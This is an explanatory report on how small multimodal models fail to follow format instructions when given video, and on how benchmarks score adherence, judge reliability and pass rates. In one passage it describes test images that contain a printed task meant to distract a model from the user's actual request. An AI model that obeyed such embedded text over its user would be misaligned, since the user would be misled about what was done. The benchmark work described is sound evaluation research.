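# Instruction-Following Failures in Smaller Multimodal Models Given Video Input, and How They Are Measured

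## How a multimodal model receives a video and an instruction

A multimodal large language model takes in text together with pictures, video or sound and writes text in reply. Users usually want the reply in a particular form, such as one word, a list in time order, or a block of data that another program can load. A model that ignores such a condition has failed to follow its instruction even if every fact in the reply is right. In smaller models, this failure depends on the kind of input in ways that are hard to predict. Some follow an instruction to reply with a single letter when the question comes as text or as a picture, but not when the same question comes as a video. Others do worst on plain text.

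This section follows a single request from video file to reply. The input is a ten-second clip of a person making one sign in Chinese National Sign Language. The accompanying text lists four possible meanings (A, laptop; B, warrior; C, because; D, to send a message) and ends with an instruction to reply with the letter only. The right answer is A. The example closely resembles a question in *CNSL-bench* (Zhao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 models on questions of this kind, including one about this sign. The clips in that benchmark last about four seconds on average, but this example uses ten to give rounder numbers.

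### From frames to visual tokens

At 24 frames per second, the clip holds 240 still pictures, or frames. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much input it can process at once, and a long video would exceed it. So a sampler first selects some frames and drops the rest. *HAS* (2026), a paper on improving this selection, describes it as choosing K frames out of T, with K much smaller than T. The model then answers using only those K frames and the question. Ideally, the sampler would choose the frames that make the right answer most probable, but finding them would require running the model on every possible set of K frames, which is infeasible in practice.

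Most systems space the frames evenly. "Frame rate" here means the number of frames sampled per second of video, which has little to do with the camera's recording rate. In its guide to the Gemini models, Google gives a default of one frame per second, or ten frames for the clip, and warns that fast action may lose detail. That rate is low for a sign that may depend on one tap of the hand. Zhao and colleagues ran their test at 2 and at 10 frames per second, which would be 20 or 100 frames for this clip.

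Samplers often also set a minimum and maximum number of frames. Brkic, Filali Razzouki and colleagues (2025), in *Frame Sampling Strategies Matter*, took two frames per second but never fewer than 4 or more than 96 in total. At that rate, the ten-second clip yields 20 frames, which is within the limits. A 17-minute video, the average length in one of their two test sets, is capped at 96 frames, or about one every eleven seconds instead of two per second.

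These settings change results. Brkic and colleagues ran four small models under the same sampling rule and compared the scores with those the developers had published. On a set of short clips, InternVL3-2B fell from about 70% to 65%. Ovis2-2B, which trailed both InternVL3-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B in the published figures, now matched them. The published ranking had partly reflected how many frames each developer used. The scores measure only accuracy, not whether frame count affects the *form* of a reply, but differences between models' video scores can come partly from how the frames were sampled. *Video-IFBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of instruction following on video, also had to use different inputs for different models. It gave Gemini models one frame per second and GPT-5.4 a fixed 50 frames, the most its interface accepted. Models that cannot process sound got timestamped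 subtitles instead.

Each sampled frame next goes through a vision encoder, a neural network that divides the picture into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers describing its content. According to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), InternVL3.5, an open family of models from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, divides a picture of 448 by 448 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 squares, which makes 1,024 lists. It then merges each block of four neighbouring lists into one, leaving a grid of 16 by 16, or 256 lists. A much smaller network, the projector (some papers call it a connector or merger), converts each of these into a visual token, which has the same format that the language model uses for words.

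Families count differently. InternVL models produce a fixed 256 tokens per tile, a tile being one 448-pixel square, while in Qwen models the number varies with the size of the picture, as *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) notes. That paper let InternVL split a large picture into as many as 12 tiles plus a reduced copy of the whole, so a single picture could take up 3,328 visual tokens. Google's models use 66 or 258 tokens per frame, depending on a resolution setting, and another 32 per second for sound. For the ten-second clip, without sound and with one tile per frame, the totals are:

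| Model and sampling | Frames | Tokens per frame | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, 1 frame per second, low resolution | 10 | 66 | 660 |
| Gemini, 1 frame per second, higher resolution | 10 | 258 | 2,580 |
| InternVL3.5, 2 frames per second | 20 | 256 | 5,120 |
| InternVL3.5, 10 frames per second | 100 | 256 | 25,600 |

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained the InternVL3.5 family with a context window of 32,000 tokens, so ten seconds of densely sampled video would fill most of it. Google now also offers an "agentic" mode, in which the model selects which parts of the video to load and at what frame rate. Google reports that this saves up to 88% of the tokens on long videos, but the fixed frame rate remains the default.

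### One row of tokens, and a reply written piece by piece

Text needs less processing than video. Software splits it into words and fragments of words, called text tokens, and looks up a list of numbers for each. It then joins the visual and text tokens into a single sequence, the prompt. Some models interleave the two. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes prompts with a short written timestamp before each group of frames. Google advises users to put their text after the video. In the example, which follows that order, the prompt starts with hundreds or thousands of visual tokens, followed by the question, the four options, and the instruction "reply with the letter only". The model receives that instruction in the same sequence as the visual tokens, not through a separate channel, and its influence on the reply depends on training.

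The model now computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the row, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer row. This goes on until the pick is a special token that marks the end of the reply, or until the reply reaches a preset maximum length. Wang and colleagues write the probability as

p_θ(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}),

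where x_i is the next token, the earlier tokens may be text or image, and θ stands for the numbers that the model has learned. Their training penalty is the negative logarithm of this probability for the token that really did come next, and in sample conversations they count only the tokens of the response. In other words, a model learns to answer with a bare letter from examples in which a bare letter followed such an order. Nothing in the procedure guarantees that a habit learned mostly on text and pictures will survive behind several thousand tokens of video.

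Each token in a reply depends on the ones before it, so the first token strongly affects the form of the reply. If it is "A", the next token is likely to be the end marker, whereas "The" will probably lead to a sentence. Zhao and colleagues ran most of their open models at a temperature of 1.0, which means the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. The same model can therefore return a letter on one run and a paragraph on the next.

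### Four replies to the same request

Here are four replies that the request might produce.

| Reply | Right answer? | Required form? |
|---|---|---|
| "A" | Yes | Yes |
| "C" | No | Yes |
| A paragraph explaining that the hands type and then open a lid, so the sign means "laptop" | Yes | No |
| One phrase over and over, up to the maximum length | Impossible to tell | No |

The middle column covers correctness, which most video benchmarks measure. The right-hand column covers adherence, which means doing the specified task in the specified form, whether or not the answer is factually right.

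Large models also make the mistake of answering "C". When Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL the video of this sign, both answered "because". Models easily identified the sign as "laptop" from a written description of the same movements, which mentions striking keys. The mistake is a failure to understand the video, so a test of adherence should not count it.

A correct "A" is weak evidence of understanding, since a blind guess succeeds one time in four. In Zhao and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave a properly formed reply to every video question, but at two frames per second it picked the right option only 28.4% of the time. So a model can follow the required format perfectly and understand almost nothing in the video. A model that recognised every sign but always explained itself in a paragraph would have an accuracy of zero, because Zhao and colleagues count an answer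 as right only if it matches the reference exactly.

Developers take endless repetition seriously. The Qwen team lists excessive repetition, along with formatting errors, among the faults it trained Qwen3-VL to avoid. These faults appeared too rarely for ordinary training to correct, so the team collected prompts known to trigger them and penalised the model on those prompts. Zhao and colleagues also show a milder form of repetition, in which the model's reasoning reaches A, declares it wrong and starts again several times before ending on A. Readers can see that the model had reached the right answer in that example, which they can't determine from an endless loop.

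Liu and colleagues argue that accuracy on video does not guarantee instruction following. Their benchmark scores instruction following but does not report ordinary accuracy on the same videos. CNSL-bench measures both on one set of questions, so its figures support the distinction more directly. One of Liu and colleagues' examples shows where the two are hard to separate. A user with a cooking video asks for only the steps after the ingredients are mixed, in order and with timestamps. Each checkable requirement in an instruction is a constraint. The timestamps are a format constraint, because anyone can check for them from the reply alone. The requirement that the steps come after the mixing is a content constraint, because checking it depends on the video. A model that misjudges when the mixing happens will break the instruction because it misunderstood the video, so the two columns of the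 table are not independent in such cases.

The third reply in the table would cause an error in a script written to read one character, though a human reader might be only slightly annoyed by it, or even prefer it to a bare "A". Given eighty words, the script will reject the reply, record a wrong answer, or pick up the first capital letter it finds. Format errors matter more in function calling, where a model writes a request in a fixed syntax for another program to carry out, and a missing bracket can stop the whole job. A model stuck in a loop also costs money, because it keeps generating until it hits the limit.

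### Size, family and variant

The size of a model is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts (the θ above). There is no agreed cutoff for a small model. Brkic and colleagues set it at 4 billion parameters. In this report, "small" means roughly 2 to 9 billion, the range of most of the open models that Zhao and colleagues tested. The largest open models have hundreds of billions. The sizes in model names are rounded. For example, InternVL3.5-2B has 2.3 billion parameters and InternVL3.5-8B has 8.5 billion.

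Both of these InternVL models start from the same vision encoder, InternViT-300M, which accounts for only 0.3 billion parameters in each, so nearly the whole difference in size is in the language model. If the 2B model handles an instruction about a video worse than the 8B model does, a smaller encoder cannot be the reason. In Qwen3-VL it could be, since the 2B and 4B models have a smaller encoder than the 8B.

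Names such as 30B-A3B refer to mixture-of-experts models. Parts of these models consist of many parallel blocks, called experts, and a switching mechanism sends each token through only a few of them. Models without this arrangement are called dense. The first number in the name is the total number of parameters, and the number after the "A" is how many are active for each token. InternVL3.5-30B-A3B, for example, has 30.8 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them per token. A 30B-A3B model needs the memory of a large model but about as much computation per token as a small one, so whether it counts as small depends on whether memory or computation matters more.

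A model family is a set of models of different sizes from one developer, with a shared design and training method. Qwen3-VL comes in four dense sizes, from 2B to 32B, and two mixture-of-experts sizes, 30B-A3B and 235B-A22B. InternVL3.5 ranges from 1B to 241B-A28B. All Qwen3-VL models and nearly all InternVL3.5 models start from Qwen3 language models. When an InternVL3.5 model and a Qwen3-VL model of similar size behave differently, the cause is therefore more likely to be the encoder, the projector or the later training than the original language model.

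Many families also offer a choice between an instruct variant, which answers directly, and a thinking variant, which writes out its reasoning first. The Qwen team trains the instruct variant on ordinary question-and-answer examples and the thinking variant on examples with worked reasoning. Wang and colleagues also included reasoning examples in InternVL3.5's training, and Liu and colleagues list an instruct and a thinking version of every InternVL3.5 size they tested. For the sign-language request, a thinking variant may write hundreds of words before its letter. This reasoning does not in itself break the instruction, which applies to the final answer, so Zhao and colleagues extracted the final answers of thinking models by hand. But the reasoning and the answer usually share one output token limit, and a model that reaches the limit while still reasoning returns no letter.

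## How adherence is checked and scored

Benchmarks can include thousands of replies, and most of their conditions are harder to check than whether a reply is a single letter. Researchers therefore use programs, judge models (language models that decide whether a reply satisfies a constraint), or both. Four kinds of check are common. The choice of check and the scoring formula can change a model's score by many points even when its replies stay the same.

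### Matching an option letter

The strictest check is exact match, which Zhao and colleagues used for CNSL-bench. Under this check, "A" passes, while "(A)" and "The answer is A" fail. A more lenient program searches the reply for a pattern, such as a capital letter standing alone. It would accept "The answer is A", but it would also extract the answer A from "A person opens a laptop, so C".

Both versions mix up form and content. Xiao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *MM-IFEval-Pro*, a benchmark of instruction following on images, point out that general image benchmarks often mark a correct answer wrong because the scoring program requires a format the question never stated. When they built training questions about charts, they stated the format and ran two programs on each reply. One checks the format around the answer (for example, that it follows "Answer:"), and the other checks the number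 itself. Both programs find the answer with the same search pattern, so a correct number in the wrong format fails both checks.

The adherence rate is the share of replies in the required form, whichever letter they contain. Comparing it with accuracy gives a rough idea of how many of a model's errors are errors of form.

### Rules run by a program

A program can check many conditions besides a single letter. IFEval, a text-only benchmark that Zhou, Lu and colleagues published in 2023, was the first to use only conditions that code can verify, such as a length, a keyword or a format. Earlier evaluations had relied largely on human preference or on judge models, which Xiao and colleagues call costly and hard to reproduce. In *IF-VidCap*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count 541 prompts in IFEval, with 25 types of constraint and about 1.5 constraints per prompt.

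Video benchmarks still use such rules for some checks. In *VCIFBench*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) use code alone to check 7 of their 40 constraint types: JSON, CSV, bulleted lists, numbered lists, Markdown formatting, plain text, and the absence of contractions such as "don't".

A program scores a given reply the same way every time, but its rule may be looser than the instruction. Two replies that Xu and colleagues print show this. In the first, the user wanted the whole output to be valid JSON, and the model wrote an introduction followed by two separate JSON blocks. The program extracted everything from the first opening brace to the last closing brace, could not load it as one object, and failed the reply. The same introduction with only one block would have passed, although it would still have broken the instruction. In the second, the user wanted a bulleted list, and the program passed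 a reply that had one bullet mark in front of a paragraph of more than 200 words.

To check word counts, Xiao and colleagues count words in English replies and characters in Chinese ones, because Chinese does not put spaces between words. Any run of digits counts as one.

### A judge model that finds what the program should test

A program can check a word limit only if it has both the limit and the text the limit applies to. For example, "Summarise the clip in no more than 50 words, then list the tools" limits only the summary. Two of the video benchmarks use a judge model to supply the missing information and then use code to determine whether the reply complies, but the judge's task differs between them.

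For 11 of VCIFBench's 40 constraint types, including word limits, sentence counts, fixed opening phrases and banned words, the judge reads the instruction and supplies the parameters for a program to check. For a word limit, the judge returns the minimum and maximum, and the program counts the words. Some constraints also require judgement. One instruction prohibited using any word describing a flower's condition more than twice, so the judge had to decide which words qualified. It returned seven, from "wilting" to "deterioration", and the program counted each of them. If the judge had missed a word that the reply used three times, the reply would have passed by mistake.

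In IF-VidCap, each instruction comes with a checklist that already states the limits. The judge copies out the part of the reply that the constraint applies to. It may correct the reply while copying, so Li and colleagues put worked examples of this mistake into its prompt. If the user asked for three people and the reply lists four, the judge must copy all four. If the user asked for a table with three rows and the reply has no table, it must copy nothing.

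### A judge model that answers questions about content

Code cannot check whether a reply covers only the last ten seconds of a clip. For constraints like this, all three video benchmarks use a judge model and break the requirement into narrow questions. They differ in how they provide the judge with information about what happens in the video.

Xu and colleagues use GPT-5 as the judge and write many of its questions by hand. In one example, the user asked for a short story from the viewpoint of a cyclist on a gravel path, all in lower case and with a set ending. The reply got the lower case and the ending right. The summary constraint came with three questions about events in the video, including one about several skunks approaching the rider. The reply mentioned only one skunk, so the judge answered "no" to that question, which was enough to fail the whole summary constraint. They also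 instruct the judge to answer "no" whenever it is unsure. For constraints on the structure of the reply, such as telling events in time order, the judge also sees frames from the video.

Li and colleagues have their judge, GPT-5 mini, answer multiple-choice questions from the reply alone, without seeing the video, and they score its choices against an answer key. In their example, the video shows a man in a blue apron making coffee. If a reply puts him in a blue T-shirt, the judge chooses "blue T-shirt", which doesn't match the key. To check whether a reply left out what it should, they ask the judge which of several unwanted objects the reply mentions. The correct choice is then "none of the above".

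In Video-IFBench, the judge gets a yes-or-no question and a short written account of the relevant evidence. This means the judge doesn't have to understand the video, a task at which the tested models often fail. However, mistakes in the evidence become mistakes in the score. If the annotation misses a second skunk, a reply that correctly mentions two may fail.

### The design of the three video benchmarks

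For all three benchmarks, a model drafts instructions about a video and the constraints to check, and people correct them.

| | IF-VidCap | VCIFBench | Video-IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1,400 | 306 | about 1,500 |
| Constraint types | 27 | 40 | 39 |
| Constraints per instruction | 6 on average | mostly 4 to 7 | 1 to 15 if there is a single task |
| Video length | 2 to 60 seconds | under 2 minutes | 10 seconds to 10 minutes |
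| Tasks | captioning only | 20 types | 32 types |
| Judge model | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B |
| Main scores | CSR and ISR | CPR and IPR | TCSR and TISR |

IF-VidCap covers only video captioning. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted twelve instructions at three levels of difficulty for each of 350 clips. Human annotators changed 83.6% of the drafts, which suggests that a benchmark built by models alone would contain many faults. An item entered the final set only after three annotators agreed on it or a supervisor settled their disagreement.

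Xu and colleagues took their clips from five existing datasets and had GPT-5.2 write the instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked that the visible video supported each content constraint, and people revised what was left. One of the source datasets has pairs of clips that show the same footage forwards and backwards, so a plant that revives in one clip wilts in the other. They used these pairs for instructions with two branches, where the correct branch depends on what the video shows. A model that always takes the first branch will be right on one clip of the pair and wrong on the other. A separate set of 100 deliberately contradictory instructions does not count towards the main scores.

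VCIFBench sorts its constraints into format, content, style and structure. Its content group differs from the content constraints described earlier because it includes constraints such as banned words, which a program can check without the video. Its content scores therefore include some constraints that a model can satisfy without understanding the video.

Liu and colleagues started from more than 700 videos totaling about 49 hours. A model wrote a description of each video and a list of facts with timestamps. It worked through longer videos one minute at a time and kept a running record of people and objects, so that each person kept the same label throughout. For instructions with branches, a model then made some of the facts false, for example by changing "keyboard" to "screen", and wrote conditions from both the true and false facts so that exactly one branch was valid. People checked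 every finished item. Of the 39 constraint types, 22 concern content and 17 format.

The fewer instructions a benchmark has, the harder it is to distinguish models with similar scores. A 27% pass rate on VCIFBench's 306 instructions has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, compared with about two points for 1,500 instructions. Small gaps between models on VCIFBench may therefore be due to chance.

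### From single checks to pass rates

Every check ends in a pass or a fail. Suppose a benchmark has N instructions and instruction i carries n_i constraints. Let c_ij be 1 if the reply satisfies constraint j of instruction i, and 0 if it does not. The benchmarks combine these values in three basic ways:

CPR = Σ_i Σ_j c_ij / Σ_i n_i

CSR = (1/N) Σ_i [ (1/n_i) Σ_j c_ij ]

IPR = ISR = (1/N) Σ_i Π_j c_ij

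The constraint pass rate (CPR), which Xu and colleagues use, pools all constraints, so an instruction with six constraints counts three times as much as one with two. Li and colleagues' constraint satisfaction rate (CSR) averages the share of constraints satisfied in each instruction, so every instruction has the same weight. The instruction pass rate, called IPR in VCIFBench and ISR in IF-VidCap, is the share of instructions for which the reply satisfies every constraint.

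Liu and colleagues add a gate. Let t_i be 1 if the reply addresses all the tasks of the instruction that applies, and 0 if it leaves one out or follows the wrong branch. Then:

TCSR = (1/N) Σ_i [ t_i × (1/n_i) Σ_j c_ij ]

TISR = (1/N) Σ_i [ t_i × Π_j c_ij ]

Take two instructions. The reply to instruction A satisfies 2 of 2 constraints, and the reply to instruction B satisfies 3 of 6.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
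|---|---|---|
| CPR | (2 + 3) / (2 + 6) | 62.5% |
| CSR | (2/2 + 3/6) / 2 | 75% |
| IPR or ISR | (1 + 0) / 2 | 50% |
| TCSR, both replies on the right branch | (1 × 2/2 + 1 × 3/6) / 2 | 75% |
| TCSR, B on the wrong branch | (1 × 2/2 + 0 × 3/6) / 2 | 50% |
| TISR, in either case | (1 + 0) / 2 | 50% |

The same two replies score from 50% to 75%, depending on the metric. CSR is higher than CPR because the model followed the longer instruction less well, and CPR gives that instruction more weight. TISR does not change when B takes the wrong branch, because B had already failed. If A had taken the wrong branch, TISR would have dropped to zero.

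VCIFBench treats the choice of branch as one more constraint. A wrong choice counts as one failed constraint in CPR, although other constraints often fail with it. In TCSR, a reply that takes the wrong branch receives no credit. Such a reply also fails the instruction under the all-or-nothing scores in both benchmarks.

The all-or-nothing scores also depend heavily on the number of constraints in an instruction. A model that satisfied each constraint 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass 81% of instructions with two constraints but only 53% of those with six. An ISR from one benchmark is therefore hard to compare with an IPR from another, even though the formula is the same.

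Xu and colleagues count an empty or blocked reply as a failure, so the final score does not distinguish it from a reply that ignored the user's instruction. The provider's safety filter blocked two Gemini items, and InternVL3.5-8B returned nothing for five, or 1.6% of its instructions.

### How far judge models agree with people

Xu and colleagues had three undergraduates independently label 630 single constraints. All three gave the same verdict on 96.2% of them. GPT-5 agreed with the majority on 88.9%, and the open model GLM-4.5V on 84.9%. Some of this agreement is due to chance, since a judge that passes most replies will often match people who also pass most replies. The kappa statistic corrects for this, with 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-5 reached 0.73 and GLM-4.5V 0.56.

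An error rate of 11% matters more for whole instructions than for single constraints. Wrong passes and wrong fails partly cancel out in CPR, but under IPR a single wrong fail is enough to fail a reply that satisfied every constraint. If the errors were independent, GPT-5 would judge all the constraints correctly in only about 70% of instructions with three judged constraints.

Li and colleagues report higher agreement, at 96.3% for GPT-5 mini and about 92% for two open models. However, their procedure makes high agreement easier to reach, because the annotators were reviewing the judge's verdicts, which may have swayed them, and Li and colleagues revised the judge's prompts in response to the annotators' feedback. Agreement might well be lower on new items with annotators who had not seen the verdicts. Even on format constraints, where a program makes the final decision, the result differed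 from the human one in 3.1% of cases, likely in part because a model still picks out the text for the program to test.

Liu and colleagues tested their judge by replacing it with a smaller one, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and scoring the same replies again. Every model's overall score rose, by 0.9 to 5.4 points, and the order of the models stayed largely the same. Among the small models, TISR rose from 16.0% to 19.1% for InternVL3.5-8B and from 19.6% to 22.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B, so the gap between them barely changed.

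Comparisons between kinds of instruction were less consistent across the two judges. With the large judge, Gemini-3-Pro's TISR was 52.3% on single-task instructions and 58.8% on multi-task ones. With the small judge, the figures were 64.1% and 53.3%. The order reversed in this way for all four proprietary models tested. This matters because Liu and colleagues take the better multi-task results as a sign that numerous, complex constraints are a bigger obstacle than the number of tasks. In TCSR, the four models still did better on multi-task instructions with the small judge, but by a narrower margin. Both judges belong to the Qwen3.5 family, so swapping one for the other would not reveal an error they share.

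### Passing without looking

Even a perfect judge can pass a reply that misdescribes the video if the constraints do not depend on the video. *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* (He, Ju and colleagues, 2026) shows this with pictures. A model given only the text of the instruction described a scene that contradicted the missing picture, and the reply still passed because the constraints concerned only the text. The paper gives examples but no rate, so it remains unclear how much this inflates published scores.

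Their own benchmark, VC-IFEval, ties its 300 items to what the picture shows. A typical request is to describe a busy street but mention only what the pedestrians are doing. Each model also answers every item a second time without the picture, and a judge decides whether the picture led to a better reply. The final score is the average of two parts:

S = (1/2N) Σ_i (CFA_i + IIS_i)

CFA measures whether the reply satisfies the constraints, and IIS is 1 if the judge prefers the reply the model wrote with the picture. A model that satisfied every constraint but never did better with the picture would score 50% overall. So would a model that satisfied half the constraints and did better with the picture half the time, so it helps to look at the two parts separately. People agreed with the judge's comparisons 92% of the time.

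The same problem can arise with video. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the user asked for a prediction of what would help a business grow, including at least one detail from the success stories in the video. The reply discussed artificial intelligence, invented a detail about digital dashboards in corporate lobbies, and included nothing from the success stories. It failed that constraint but passed the other five, including one that required a clear link to business patterns visible in the video. The reply earns five passes out of six in CPR and nothing in IPR. The gate in Video-IFBench gives no credit to a reply that follows the wrong branch, but when there is only one task, it checks only that the reply addresses the task. Running each benchmark once without any video would show how much of the score a model can earn without seeing it.

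Xiao and colleagues revised the test as MM-IFEval-Pro, aiming to cover Chinese as well as English, rely less on judge models, and test whether text inside a picture can distract a model from the user's request. A fixed program checks every constraint in the 1,279 test items, so a reply cannot score higher by exploiting a judge's bias, such as a preference for long answers.

The second change adds items in which the picture contains a printed task, such as classifying a restaurant review as positive, negative or neutral, but the user asks only for a transcription of the text. A model that replies "Negative" has done the printed task instead of what the user asked, and fails. To pass, the model must read the picture and reply with a close match to the printed text. The program counts the characters it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, and this number, scaled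 by length, must be below 0.1. Adding these items lowered the score of InternVL3.5-8B from 70.5% to 64.6%, but raised that of MiniCPM-V 4.5 from 73.4% to 76.8%.

Most of the other constraints in MM-IFEval-Pro concern length, keywords, letter case or layout, and a model can satisfy these without using the picture. Xiao and colleagues kept an ordinary item only if a model's reply passed every check. This filter removes contradictory instructions, but also any that were too hard for that model.

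## One question asked in text, pictures and video

To find out whether video itself disrupts a model's replies, researchers need to change the input while keeping the task and the required form of the reply the same. They can do this with CNSL-bench, which includes the laptop question. Each of its questions comes in three versions, based on a written description, a drawing or a video, and the right reply is always a single letter. IF-VidCap, VCIFBench and Video-IFBench don't allow this comparison because all of their instructions come with a video.

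### Three versions of 6,707 signs

Zhao and colleagues started from the National Common Sign Language Dictionary, the official reference for Chinese National Sign Language, which has 8,214 entries. Some entries share the same hand movements, and some words have more than one sign. After sorting these out, they had 6,707 distinct signs and 20,121 questions, three for each sign. The descriptions and drawings came from the dictionary. The video clips came from a research dataset with several recordings of each sign, of which they kept one.

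The three versions differ in difficulty. A written description can give away the answer, as the mention of striking keys does for "laptop", while the drawing and the clip contain no such verbal hint. A gap in accuracy between text and video therefore partly reflects these hints. Adherence to the instruction is easier to compare across versions, since replying with one letter takes no knowledge of sign language.

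The three wrong options are the meanings of other signs, drawn at random. Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen-VL-Plus with wrong options closer in meaning to the right one. The model's accuracy on descriptions dropped from 72.4% to 64.3%, but its accuracy on video at two frames per second hardly changed (32.1% and 32.6%). They kept the random options because those are simpler to reproduce.

Three students of sign language, one of them hearing-impaired, answered questions on 1,500 of the signs and averaged about 97% on every kind of input. GPT-5, the best of the 21 models, scored 89.6% on descriptions, 67.0% on drawings and 53.4% on video at two frames per second, or 56.7% at ten. Zhao and colleagues published the benchmark in July 2026, but the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so GPT-5's scores are not the best that current models can do.

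Most of the small open models scored between 57% and 71% on descriptions and between 26% and 32% on video at two frames per second. Guessing gives 25%, so they recognised few signs from video, if any. InternVL3.5-2B got only 4.3% on video, and two older models from the LLaVA-NeXT family got less than 2% on descriptions. Picking letters at random would have produced higher scores than these three, so misunderstanding the signs cannot fully explain their results.

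### Which models replied with a letter

The appendix to CNSL-bench gives the missing piece, a table of what Zhao and colleagues call instruction-following accuracy. It corresponds to the adherence rate. These are the rates for the models that matter most here, with GPT-4o for comparison:

| Model | Text | Drawing | Video, 2 frames per second | Video, 10 frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B | 99.4% | 97.5% | 15.3% | 15.4% |
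| InternVL3.5-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 83.4% | 98.3% | 99.9% | 97.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 4.9% | 62.8% | 71.2% | not tested |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 4.8% | 49.8% | 64.0% | 62.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 98.9% | 99.2% | 98.6% |

Zhao and colleagues never define how they scored adherence. They do not say whether "(A)" or "A." passed, or whether a program or a person decided. In one reasoning trace they print, a model working on the laptop question restates the instruction as answering with only the letter and no explanation. The adherence rate is therefore probably the share of replies that consist of a bare letter. Consistent with this, no model's accuracy is higher than its adherence rate on the same input, as must be the case if only a bare letter can count as correct.

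InternVL3.5-2B is the clearest case of a failure specific to video. It almost always replied with a letter when given a description or a drawing, but did so for fewer than one video in six. The kind of sign made little difference. Zhao and colleagues report rates at two frames per second of 15.2% for signs that trace a shape in the air, 15.6% for signs that imitate the form of a Chinese character, and 16.4% for signs that use the manual alphabet. The larger InternVL3.5-8B always replied with a letter.

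Qwen2-VL-2B had the opposite problem, failing to give the bare letter on about one text question in six but almost never on video. The LLaVA-NeXT models broke the instruction in about 95% of their replies to text questions. They did best on video, but around a third of their replies there still failed. One possible reason is that the descriptions are in Chinese. A text question contains more Chinese than a picture or video question, which could trouble a model trained mainly on English. Zhao and colleagues did not test this. The table shows that small models do not all start failing when given video. Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen3-VL-2B, which are about as small as InternVL3.5-2B, had no trouble with any input.

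With 6,707 questions per input, the margin of error on InternVL3.5-2B's 15.3% is less than one percentage point either way, so chance does not explain the collapse. But a fault in how the software fed video to this one model could, and so could a prompt that suited it badly. The 8B model's perfect score makes a fault affecting the whole family unlikely. Zhao and colleagues show none of InternVL3.5-2B's malformed replies, so a reader cannot tell whether it wrote paragraphs, repeated itself or returned nothing. These faults would have different causes and different fixes.

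### Wrong letters and missing letters

Zhao and colleagues publish accuracy and adherence in separate tables. Dividing one by the other gives a figure they do not report, the accuracy among the replies that had the required form. If a reply can be right only when it is a bare letter, then

accuracy = adherence rate × accuracy among adherent replies.

For InternVL3.5-2B at two frames per second, 15.3% of 6,707 questions is about 1,026 replies with a letter. An accuracy of 4.29% is about 288 right answers. So the model was right in 288 of the 1,026 cases where it gave a letter, or 28%. The same division for other models and inputs gives:

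| Model and input | Accuracy | Adherence rate | Accuracy among adherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B, text | 58.7% | 99.4% | 59.0% |
| InternVL3.5-2B, drawing | 33.4% | 97.5% | 34.2% |
| InternVL3.5-2B, video | 4.3% | 15.3% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, text | 43.4% | 83.4% | 52.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, video | 27.2% | 99.9% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, video | 28.4% | 100% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, video | 26.4% | 100% | 26.4% |
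| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, text | 1.7% | 4.9% | 34.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, drawing | 17.5% | 62.8% | 27.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, video | 18.7% | 71.2% | 26.2% |

All the video rows are at two frames per second.

On video, InternVL3.5-2B differs from similar small models mainly in its severe formatting problem. When it answered with a letter, it was right about as often as Qwen2-VL-2B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen3-VL-2B, and all four did only slightly better than guessing. Its overall accuracy is much lower than theirs, but these figures don't show that it understands sign videos much less well.

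Among LLaVA-NeXT-7B's adherent replies, accuracy was higher on text (34%) than on video (26%), as with nearly every other model. Across all its replies, accuracy was eleven times higher on video than on text, which on its own would suggest that the model understands a sign better from seeing it than from reading about it. The 34% figure is based on only about 330 replies, but its margin of error of roughly five points is small enough to distinguish it from the video figure.

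GPT-5's drop from 89.6% on text to 53.4% on video was purely a failure of understanding, because the model answered with a letter every time and lost points only for wrong letters.

The calculation assumes that malformed replies counted as wrong. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's 1.7% on text is good evidence for this, because its score could hardly have fallen so far below 25% if Zhao and colleagues had left those replies out. The calculation also assumes that "instruction following" in their table means giving the same bare letter that their accuracy score required. If their adherence check had been much looser, many replies would have passed it and then failed the exact match, and some figures in the right-hand column would probably have dropped well below 25%. But the lowest in the full tables is 24.1%, for LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B on video, which is within the range expected from guessing.

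The weakest assumption is about the malformed replies. The 28% covers only the videos for which InternVL3.5-2B gave a letter, and these are not a random sample. Perhaps the model gave a bare letter when it could not identify the sign and wrote a paragraph when it could, in which case 28% understates its ability to recognise signs. The reverse is just as possible. If every malformed reply contained the right answer, the model would have identified 89% of the signs, and if none did, 4.3%. A figure near 89% is hard to believe when GPT-5 scored 53.4%, but the published data cannot otherwise narrow the range. Narrowing it further would require reading the malformed replies or rerunning the model so that it must choose one of the four letters.

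### Leaving malformed replies out of the score

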